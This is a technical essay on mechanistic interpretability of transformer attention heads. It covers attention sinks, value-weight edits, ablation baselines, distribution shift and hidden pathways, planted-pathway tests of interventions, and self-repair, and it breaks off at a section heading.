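Editing a single head can affect nearly all of a text because of attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first one, that gets a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) found that from the ninth token onwards, heads in GPT-2 put 0.403 of their attention on the first token, compared with an average of 0.003 on each of the next three.

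The input at the first position hardly varies between texts. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects it. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's state has zero variance across texts, as *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) points out. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that an attention sink still forms at the first position within two layers when the marker is removed, and describes the representation there as empty of meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to the vector that encodes the first position, after the first MLP layer has processed it.

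Write x_1 for the input at the first position. A value-weight edit D changes the head's write at position i by

A_i1 x_1 D W_O + Σ_{j>1} A_ij x_j D W_O

The vector x_1 D W_O is nearly the same in every text, and A_i1 is often large. The edit therefore adds almost the same vector at most positions, whether or not the text contains anything the researcher meant to affect.

An attention sink normally adds little to a head's weighted average of value vectors, because its own value vector is short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the median length of a sink's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 of a typical value vector's length in the same head. If a head puts 0.4 of its attention on a first token whose value vector is a tenth of the typical length, that token contributes 0.04 typical lengths to the average. An edit that raises the value vector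 to the typical length increases the contribution to 0.4, which could be most of the head's output.

Doubling W_V is unlikely to cause this, since it only doubles a short vector. A rank-one addition D = p qᵀ is riskier. If p picks out "France" but x_1 also has a component along p, the head will promote "Paris" throughout every text. One can prevent this by first removing the sink's direction from p:

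p′ = p − x_1ᵀ (x_1 p) / ‖x_1‖²

Now x_1 p′ = 0, so the edit doesn't change the first token's value. This equality is exact when the first token is always the same, and approximate otherwise. Using p′ also weakens the response to "France" if the inputs for "France" and the first token overlap. Removing a direction can also lengthen the sink's value vector if it was short because large components cancelled.

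Shrinking the sink's value may also be harmful. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the value vector at the sink to zero. Some heads had been writing very little, in directions unlike those of the other value vectors. Without the sink's value, the outputs of all these heads moved towards the average direction of the other value vectors. This supports the paper's hypothesis that the sink's value cancels the combined output of many small attention weights. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) similarly describes the sink's contribution as a bias that all positions share.

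DeepSeek-V4 gives heads another way to attend to nothing. The model adds a learned number for each head to the denominator of that head's softmax, so the attention weights can sum to less than one. The missing weight has no value vector, and a value edit can't enlarge it.

### Installing an association in an attention head

Oskin's experiments show how hard it is to keep an attention edit local. Oskin tried to teach a 12-layer model arbitrary associations ("after token A, predict token B") by rewriting one component that the model hardly used, either an MLP unit or an attention channel (one value coordinate of one head). The new read weights matched the layer's typical input when A was the current token, and the new write weights raised the logit of B. Editing a channel changes one column of W_V and the matching row of W_O.

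The table shows each type of edit at the weakest strength that worked. Held-out loss is the average of −log p(correct token), measured in nats, on text the model did not see in training.

| Component | Strength | Held-out loss | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 3.173 | n/a | n/a |
| MLP unit | 1 | 3.181 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 |
| Attention channel | 8 | 3.501 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1142 |

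Both edits made B the top prediction, but the channel edit raised the loss by 0.328 nats and the MLP edit by only 0.008. The channel edit also pushed B well down the ranking in places where A was absent. Oskin counted an edit as a success only if B reached the top ten after A, B was not promoted elsewhere, and the loss rose by less than 10%. By this standard, 32% of MLP edits succeeded, compared with 10% of channel edits. The channel edit in the table narrowly fails to meet the loss limit.

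The difference comes from the attention average. An MLP unit reads only the current position, so it can respond fully to A and stay almost silent elsewhere. A channel with read weights p delivers

Σ_j A_ij (x_j p)

Where A is the current token, the channel collects only a share A_ii of the response to A. If that share is 0.2, the edit has to be five times as strong to produce the full response, and the extra strength also multiplies whatever the channel collects at every other position. Oskin measured an average of +0.38 where A was the current token and −0.06 where it was absent, a difference about a third as large as an MLP unit produces.

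Some heads are easier to edit locally than others. In a separate set of trials, using the least active channel in a layer gave a local association 1% of the time. Choosing the head that responded most sharply to A raised this to 8%. Local edits to attention are therefore possible but rare, at least in this small model. This also means that failing to install a behaviour in a head is poor evidence that the head has nothing to do with that behaviour.

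Turning up an existing channel works much better. When Oskin multiplied a channel's activation where it was already active, the tokens it promotes moved in the expected direction in 88 to 91% of trials, close to the 93 to 94% for MLP units. The movement was about a quarter as large as for MLP units, and the tokens that other components promote hardly changed. Multiplying the activation only amplifies what the head has already collected, so the edit doesn't have to make the head detect anything new.

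When a channel's activation is negative, amplifying it demotes the tokens it would otherwise promote. When Oskin ignored the sign, the success rate fell to 47–49%, about chance. The experimenter also chose where to apply the gain, whereas scaling the channel's column of W_V would amplify the channel at every position. These results therefore don't show that the corresponding weight edit would be local.

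### Using a head as a marker

Oskin got around the limit by using two components. A head in layer 8 attends to an earlier token C and writes a random direction into the residual stream as a marker. An MLP unit in layer 10 reads the marker and promotes the target token. Unlike a value edit alone, the unit has a threshold, set from its readings at positions the edit does not target, so a weak trace of the marker barely activates it.

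The marker head also needs new queries and keys, so the edit no longer changes only value weights. Oskin adds a term to the head's attention scores that favours positions with C. Oskin scales this term to the normal spread of the head's scores, because the head would not attend to C if the term were too small and would attend only to C if it were too large.

In one example, the head marked "did" and the MLP unit promoted "good" in response. The rank of "good" improved from 920 to 3 where the head fired and went from 1751 to 1816 elsewhere. This edit raised the loss by 0.111 nats, about a third of the increase from the channel edit in the table but 14 times that from the MLP edit. An MLP unit could not have this effect alone, because it receives information about earlier tokens only through attention.

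Across 24 combinations of tokens, the target had a median rank of 29 when C had occurred earlier and 4,970 when it had not. Some setting brought the target into the top ten for 96% of the combinations, but only 54% had a setting that did so while raising the loss by less than 10%. The smallest increase in loss among the settings that reached the top ten was 0.029 nats. The results depend heavily on measuring the marker's representation at the point where it reaches the unit. When Oskin estimated this from two positions, the ratio between the target's ranks without and with the marker was 5.1, and with the full sample it rose to 71.6.

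### Measuring off-target change

Mean held-out loss is the simplest test for off-target effects, but it can hide rare, severe damage. An increase of 0.008 nats could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss on one token in a thousand rose by 8 nats while the rest stayed the same. Checking the largest per-token increases as well as the mean helps distinguish these cases.

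Measuring small increases in loss also requires enough text. Basavaraj and Kumar edited one head at a time, removing the component of its output along the head's own value vector at that position. They ranked the heads by the change in loss on each of two separate sets of 64 documents, each 128 tokens long. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M, so a ranking from one such set would be partly noise for these two Pythia models.

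Tests on unrelated tasks can find damage that the average loss misses. With grouped-query attention, the most useful tasks depend on the other heads in the edited group. But a difference in generated text is not enough to show damage. Bainsla changed only how Gemma 4 stores its keys and values, which affects the results only through rounding. The generated text still differed on 88 of 432 prompts, though only two final answers changed. Comparing probabilities on the same fixed text, as in teacher forcing, avoids most of this problem.

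With the text fixed, one can also see where the predictions change. One can compute the KL divergence between the original and edited models at each position, then average it separately over the positions the edit is meant to affect, later positions in the same texts, and positions in texts without the target. If the divergence is about equally high in all three, a sink may be responsible. One can check this by comparing the length of A_i1 x_1 D W_O with that of the whole change in the head's write.

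Edits to early layers are likely to spread further than edits to late ones. Oskin added vectors to the residual stream at 10% of positions and measured the change in the final state. The median change at the other positions was 0.40 times the median at those 10% when the vectors were added before the first layer, and 0.04 times when they were added before the last. Unlike these additions, a value-weight edit acts at every position, so an experimenter has to decide which positions count as the target before measuring how far the effect spreads.

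## Distribution shift in edited models

Removing a head's contribution can give later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. The second premise of the argument from a value-weight edit is that distribution shift doesn't cause the change in behaviour.

Suppose a head writes the vector a(1, −1), where a lies between 1 and 3 on every text. A unit in a later MLP layer computes ReLU(1 − a), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the unit outputs 0 in every normal run. If someone sets the head's value weights to zero, a becomes 0 and the unit outputs 1. The model may then give wrong answers only because of that unit. Fixing a at 2 on every text would remove just as much information about the text but keep the unit's output at 0.

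### Choosing what replaces a head's write

One can split a head's write on a given text into its average μ over some set of reference texts and a deviation δ from that average:

r = μ + δ

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and its deviation from that mean, δ, while mean ablation removes only δ. The choice of baseline therefore affects what an ablation tests. The paper zeroes groups of heads to see what happens when they are completely off, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on them in that sense.

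| Baseline | What replaces the head's write | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | What happens if the head is completely off? |
| Mean | μ | How much does the model rely on differences in the head's write between texts? |
| Resampled | the write from a random other text | What happens if the head writes something realistic but wrong? |
| Counterfactual | the write from a matched text | Does the write carry the one thing that differs between the two texts? |
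| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do if the write carried no information about the text? |

The constant baselines correspond to weight edits. With W_V set to zero, the head still writes b_V W_O at every position, so the choice of bias determines the baseline:

- Setting b_V to zero gives zero ablation.
- Replacing b_V with b_V + m W_V gives mean ablation, where m is the average of x̄_i over the reference texts and positions.
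- Training b_V to do as little damage as possible gives the best constant that the head's output weights can produce.

Resampled and counterfactual writes depend on a second text, so no fixed edit can reproduce them.

There is no general reason to expect a head to be neutral when it outputs zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value. Even so, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean activation. One possible reason is that many units in such networks output zero on most images anyway.

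*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a way to compare baselines on a pair of prompts. If a component's two normal values have midpoint m and differ by Δ, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose measures how far a value is from the midpoint of the two normal values, in units of half their difference, so the normal values have doses of 1 and −1. If a component outputs 3 on a singular prompt and 5 on a plural one, zeroing it gives a dose of 4, because zero is four times as far from the midpoint as either normal value. Mean ablation has a dose near zero on average if the reference texts are balanced, but not for every pair. The same replacement gives a larger dose when the normal difference is smaller, so zeroing a head on a hundred pairs produces interventions of different strengths.

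Ablation and patching can disagree because they change a component's output by different amounts. With the same numbers, patching between the two prompts changes the output by 2, while zeroing it removes 3 or 5, depending on the prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses this difference in an idealised model and concludes that the two experiments measure different quantities, whose values diverge when several components carry the same information.

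In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the measured effect of ablating one head depended heavily on the baseline, the value that replaced the head's output. A sparse autoencoder describes each residual stream vector as a combination of a few learned directions called features. One such feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut this feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean over the same test sequences raised it by 7%. Replacing any single head's output in the layer with its mean changed the activity by at most about 14%.

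Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, but mean ablation suggests that the feature depends mainly on the constant part of what head 3 writes, which carries no information about whether a phrase has occurred before. Someone who had run only the zero ablation would probably have described a simple connection from one head to one feature. Both experiments cover one feature in one layer, and neither tests whether several heads supply the information together.

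The disagreement between baselines was already clear in 2024. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes between the damage a replacement does by deleting information the model needs and the damage it does by inserting misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. A spoofed value might make the model treat the text as a different text, or it might conflict with what other components write and produce a state that never occurred in training.

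Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, found by gradient descent starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the text can do less damage than the best constant, because an average over many constants can't beat the best of them. For the median component of GPT-2 small on name prediction, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. So for a typical component, most of the damage under the older methods came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

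Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This makes it a good default for testing whether what a head writes carries information about the text. It is worse at finding a head that does the same useful thing on every prompt. If the correct answer to every prompt in a test is a name and a head always promotes names, the best constant can reproduce that contribution, so the head will look unimportant even though zero ablation would reveal its effect.

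### Harmless and misleading shift

Even a realistic replacement for one head can produce an unrealistic residual stream, because the other heads still write what they wrote before. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example of this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's vectors for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a vector outside the disc, at distance √2 r from the centre. They prove that for any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, swapping coordinates between some of its points gives a point outside the shape.

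They also found shifted activations in three widely used types of experiment on real models. This doesn't invalidate those experiments, because some shifts are harmless. If a weight matrix maps a direction to zero, changes along that direction don't affect its output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a quantity, changing it from 2 to 5 won't affect the answer, even if 5 never normally occurs with the vector's other values.

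A shift is harmful when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with three ReLU units whose outputs are added to give a score, with a positive score meaning class A. To turn class B inputs into class A, an experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages. The table shows what each unit then does.

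| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works on both B inputs. On the first, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second, it uses unit 1, which a natural class A input also uses. Counting changed answers would give a perfect success rate, even though the first success isn't evidence of how the model normally recognises class A.

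An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to the example, the first patched input switches from class A to class C once the signal exceeds 0.75. Natural inputs don't switch until the signal reaches at least 1.25. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the problem. Testing every context is impossible in practice, so this kind of damage can easily go unnoticed.

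Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim. Activating a hidden pathway may not matter if the aim is to show that someone can control a model's answer by changing a direction, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to show how the model normally finds the answer. Grant and colleagues reduce shifts by training the intervention to produce vectors close to natural ones. On synthetic data, this cut a measure of the distance between natural and patched vectors from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. But they acknowledge that a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for telling which shifts would undermine a given claim.

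### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had earlier shown how a patch can create a pathway by combining two directions that do nothing separately. Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. All the information passes through the third.

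Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output, but here the third unit hasn't changed. The patch instead used the difference between the two inputs' values for the first unit to activate the second. Patching either of those units alone would not have changed the output.

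Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on name prediction. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer in the intended way. They applied DAS to the units of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The layer has 3,072 units but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output.

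Patching along the fitted direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero shrank this reduction to 13.5%, and patching the entire layer increased the difference by 8%. Even with random weights in the layer, there was a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect does not require a learned mechanism in that layer. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of a fitted direction that does not affect the mover heads lowered its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

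Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same test would reject a correct explanation. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which carries the information. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching from 5 into 1 along the second part gives an output of 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. Natural activity often varies partly along directions that don't affect the next layer, and they see no reason to call this an illusion.

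They also think that the GPT-2 result is weak. The patch changed the model's preferred name in 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A reduction of about 50% in the logit difference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on factual recall, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

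Wu and colleagues are right that splitting a direction and testing the remainder can't settle the question, but the evidence from patching the whole layer doesn't depend on that split. Patching all three hidden units of the copying network moves the output from 1 to 5, as it should if the network uses them, whereas patching the whole MLP layer in GPT-2 didn't help change the answer at all. The layer could still contain two useful signals that always cancel, but the success with random weights makes this seem unlikely.

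A low rate of changed answers does not show that a component is irrelevant, because a component can contribute to an answer without being able to reverse it. When Wu and colleagues fitted directions to single heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, none of the directions changed any answers in the intended way. Yet two of those heads, 6 and 10, are inhibition heads that help the model avoid the repeated name.

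### Dormant pathways in value weights

Makelov and colleagues patched activations, but their argument extends to weight edits. They show that subtracting one direction from an MLP layer's activations has exactly the same effect on the layer's output as a rank-one change to its output weights. In GPT-2 XL, they used such subtractions to approximate an existing method for editing facts. Most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the output weights map to zero. Without that part, the edits scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. This result concerns MLP weights, so value weights need a separate argument.

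A head's output weights map its 64-dimensional value vector to 768 dimensions and usually preserve all 64, so patching the value vector can't draw on a component that has no effect on the head's output. The value weights, however, map 768 input dimensions to 64, so at least 704 independent input directions have no effect on the value vector. An edit can connect one of these directions to one that does affect it.

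Suppose a head has one value coordinate and value weights (0, 1), so it reads only the second coordinate of its input. It attends to a noun whose input is (1, 1) if the noun is plural and (−1, 1) if it is singular. The value is 1 either way, so the head carries no information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

A researcher notices that the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 separates the two inputs and removes it from what the head reads. The new value weights are

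(I − u uᵀ) W_V = (−½, ½)

The value is now 0 for the plural noun and 1 for the singular one. An edit meant to remove information about number has made the head carry it. If the model then makes agreement errors with plural nouns, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head had been helping with agreement.

One can rule this out by first projecting u onto the directions that W_V reads and rescaling the result to length one. Here that gives (0, 1), and removing it makes the value 0 for both nouns. With this projection, the edited head's values are always a fixed function of its original values, so the edit can't introduce information that the head didn't have. Singular directions with nonzero singular values already lie in the space that W_V reads. The direction used in a rank-one addition that an optimiser has fitted to produce a particular answer usually doesn't, and in that case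 the edit's success is little evidence of what the head did before.

Projection doesn't prevent later layers from responding abnormally. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that every later component ignores, and found none. We therefore can't assume that a value-weight edit in that part of the model is strictly harmless, and whether the resulting shift matters depends on how the later layers respond to it.

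### Planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which interventions work for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained models and turning them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

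In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each intervention changed the residual stream at one position in one layer. Some interventions copied the whole vector from a prompt with the opposite answer, some added the average difference between the vectors for the two kinds of prompt, and others used directions fitted by DAS. An intervention succeeded if the model switched to the other answer.

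A planted unit reads the normalised input x̃ of a later MLP layer and computes

a = ReLU(uᵀx̃ − b)

The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of uᵀx̃ on any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention can still push the input past the threshold. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time and sent their output to four kinds of destination:

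- In the silent version, the units are new and write directly to the stream.
- In the hijacked version, they drive one existing MLP unit that affects the answer.
- In the distributed version, they drive 64 existing units.
- In the in-range version, they drive 128 existing units but never push any of them outside its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

If a success disappeared when they turned the planted pathways off, they counted it as a right answer from the wrong mechanism.

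Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be detected by how far the altered vector lies from the vectors in normal runs. They measured this distance in several ways and scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural vector and the distance from the local natural subspace scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

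Scores below 0.5 mean that the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural vectors than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while altering it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. A small shift at the edited location is therefore poor evidence that an intervention is safe.

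Their alternative tests whether the model needs unusual downstream activity to reach the new answer. For each later MLP unit, they record the range of values it takes on normal prompts with the same answer as the altered run. They then repeat the altered run with each unit clamped to its range, and measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears. If most of the preference remains, the model didn't need unusual activity. The test doesn't require knowing where the planted pathways are. A second version first moves each layer's activity towards the nearest natural combinations of values, and then clamps it.

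The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models on the pronoun task.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural vector | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Hijacked | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| In-range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Clamping works well on the first three kinds of pathway, but this is partly by design, because all three push individual units outside their normal ranges. On the in-range pathways, which are a better test, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models across both tasks. Projection raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, projection scored only 0.48, and no method was reliably better than chance.

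Optimisation made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen fitted DAS directions in models with one of the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successes on pronouns depended mainly on the planted units. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity downstream cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. So optimisation could have produced directions that used the model's own mechanism, but the planted one was easier to exploit. The penalty helped much less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on pronouns still used the planted units.

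They also looked for the same warning sign in the unmodified models, flagging a success if clamping removed more than a typical normal preference for the answer. Under the standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were flagged in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen2.5-7B. But when they ran DAS in Qwen2.5-7B with the main one or four directions of variation excluded, about 30% of its successes on agreement were flagged. These are only candidates, because nobody planted the pathways and later layers may also react to the clamping itself.

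The low rate suggests that few edits succeeded through pathways that push single units out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range combinations. In-range combinations could therefore be common in unmodified models without showing up in these results.

All of these experiments changed activations at one position, whereas a value-weight edit acts at every position and can change where later heads attend, so the 0.8% figure does not directly apply to such edits. The clamping covered only MLP units at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention. But a head can write only within the span of its output weights, which may give it fewer ways to reach a hidden pathway than replacing the whole stream would.

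A similar test should work for value weights. One could zero a head's value weights, clamp later units to their ranges in the original model, and see whether the lost behaviour returns. If it does, the edit probably broke the behaviour by causing abnormal activity, as in the example with the unit ReLU(1 − a). If it doesn't, missing information becomes a more likely explanation, but an unusual combination of normal values could still be responsible.

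### Does removing weights avoid the choice of baseline?

Parameter decomposition has the same problem, even though it removes a piece of the weights and doesn't require the experimenter to choose a replacement activation. Removing a rank-one piece p qᵀ of the value weights subtracts (x̄_i p) qᵀ from the head's value, which sets the piece's contribution to zero. If m_p is the average of x̄_i p over many texts, removing the piece and adding m_p qᵀ to the value bias replaces the contribution with its mean instead. Both are edits to parameters, but they can have very different effects. In the pronoun example from GPT-2 small, removing the direction that promotes "herself" and "her" takes away a write of length about 17. Replacing its reading with the overall average would change the typical write for each pronoun by only about 0.2.

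Subtracting a piece has the practical advantage of requiring no reference texts. But that doesn't make it neutral, since zeroing a head's output requires none either and isn't neutral.

The best reply to the objection about distribution shift comes from how *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) define an unused piece of the weights. Both require the output to stay the same at every point along a path from the full weights to the weights without the unused pieces, so it doesn't matter that the path ends at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that weights can be unused because they read from directions absent from the current input. These weights already contribute nothing, so removing them causes no shift.

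This answer works for pieces that a model isn't using, but not for the ones it is using, which are usually the ones researchers want to understand. After "The princess lost", removing one piece of the output weights changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The removal might have left later layers with no information about gender, so they fell back on the more common pronoun. Or those layers might normally receive a zero along that piece's direction after "The prince lost", in which case the removal supplied wrong information about gender rather than none. Replacing the piece's contribution with its average over sentences about men and women would help distinguish these explanations, and that requires choosing a baseline.

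## How the rest of the network responds to an edit

An edit to a head's value weights changes the input to every later layer, and those layers' responses may hide the damage or make it worse. The third premise of the argument from a value-weight edit is that the rest of the network works as it did before. If this premise fails, the change in behaviour is a poor measure of what the head contributed.

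### Direct and total effects

A head's output at the last position can affect the logits in two ways. It stays in the residual stream up to the unembedding matrix, and it changes what later components add to the stream. The *direct effect* of an edit is the change in the logits through the first route alone, with the outputs of all later components and the final normalisation held fixed. The *total effect* is the change when everything after the head recomputes, as it does in a normal run of the edited model.

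For a value-weight edit D, the direct effect on the logit difference between tokens A and B is

x̄_i D W_O (w_A − w_B) / s

where i is the last position, w_A and w_B are the two tokens' columns of W_U, and s is the number by which the final normalisation divided in the original run. (Any learned scale is folded into W_U.) The total effect has no such formula, so one has to run the edited model.

If a head contributes 1.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", zeroing its value weights has a direct effect of −1.0. If later heads then contribute 0.7 more than before, the total effect is only −0.3, and the head looks less than a third as important as its direct effect indicates. But the last two columns show another way the same numbers can arise.

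| Contribution to the logit difference | Backup: before | Backup: after | Suppression: before | Suppression: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later heads | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

In backup, later heads take over work that the edited head normally does, so the total effect understates its contribution. In suppression, later heads were already cancelling 0.7 of the head's write, and they stop when the edit leaves nothing to cancel. The total effect of 0.3 is then a fair measure of how much difference the head normally makes. Researchers call both *self-repair*, although later heads replace the edited head's work only in backup.

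Comparing a head's direct and total effects can reveal repair only if the head itself writes towards the answer. In the induction example, the previous-token head writes at "sat", not at the last position, so its direct effect on the prediction is zero even though copying depends on it. The gap between its two effects therefore does not show whether repair occurred.

### Self-repair in whole layers and single heads

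McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the total and direct effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also damage the layers that depend on it.

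Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, now lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the repair after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer.

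Earlier work on name prediction found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout might explain them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favor networks with backups. But McGrath and colleagues also found backup behavior in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

Ablating a single head is a less drastic change than removing a whole layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama 7B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

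Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens the correct logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Ablating a head in an early layer often made later components perform worse, which added to the loss. One therefore can't correct a measured effect by assuming that the network always restores a fixed share of what was lost, such as 70%.

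Part of the MLP response came from a few units. In Llama 7B, the most helpful unit in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But different units responded on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens, so a list of backup components from one set of prompts may not apply to another.

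### Repair by normalisation

The final normalisation can restore part of a logit without any later component responding. If an ablation shortens the residual stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change in the correct logit ℓ as

Δℓ = (S/S′ − 1) ℓ + (S/S′) Δ_direct

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02. The first term adds 0.30, the second subtracts 0.51, and the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

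The last layer of Pythia-160M isolates this mechanism, because attention and the MLP run in parallel there and only normalisation comes after the heads. Heads in that layer still showed repair. Among the tokens where one of these heads mattered most, the normalisation divisor shrank on 90.66% when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, and on all of them when the output was zeroed.

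Across many layers, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough, partly because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. They also give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The more recent experiments in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attribute much less to normalisation, at most 4.5% in the responses checked. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap. Rescaling adds a fixed percentage of the measured quantity, and a logit difference is usually much smaller than a logit. Replacing the logit of 15 in the example above with a logit difference of 3 gives 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, so normalisation hides very little. This is another reason to report logit differences.

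### Backup or existing suppression?

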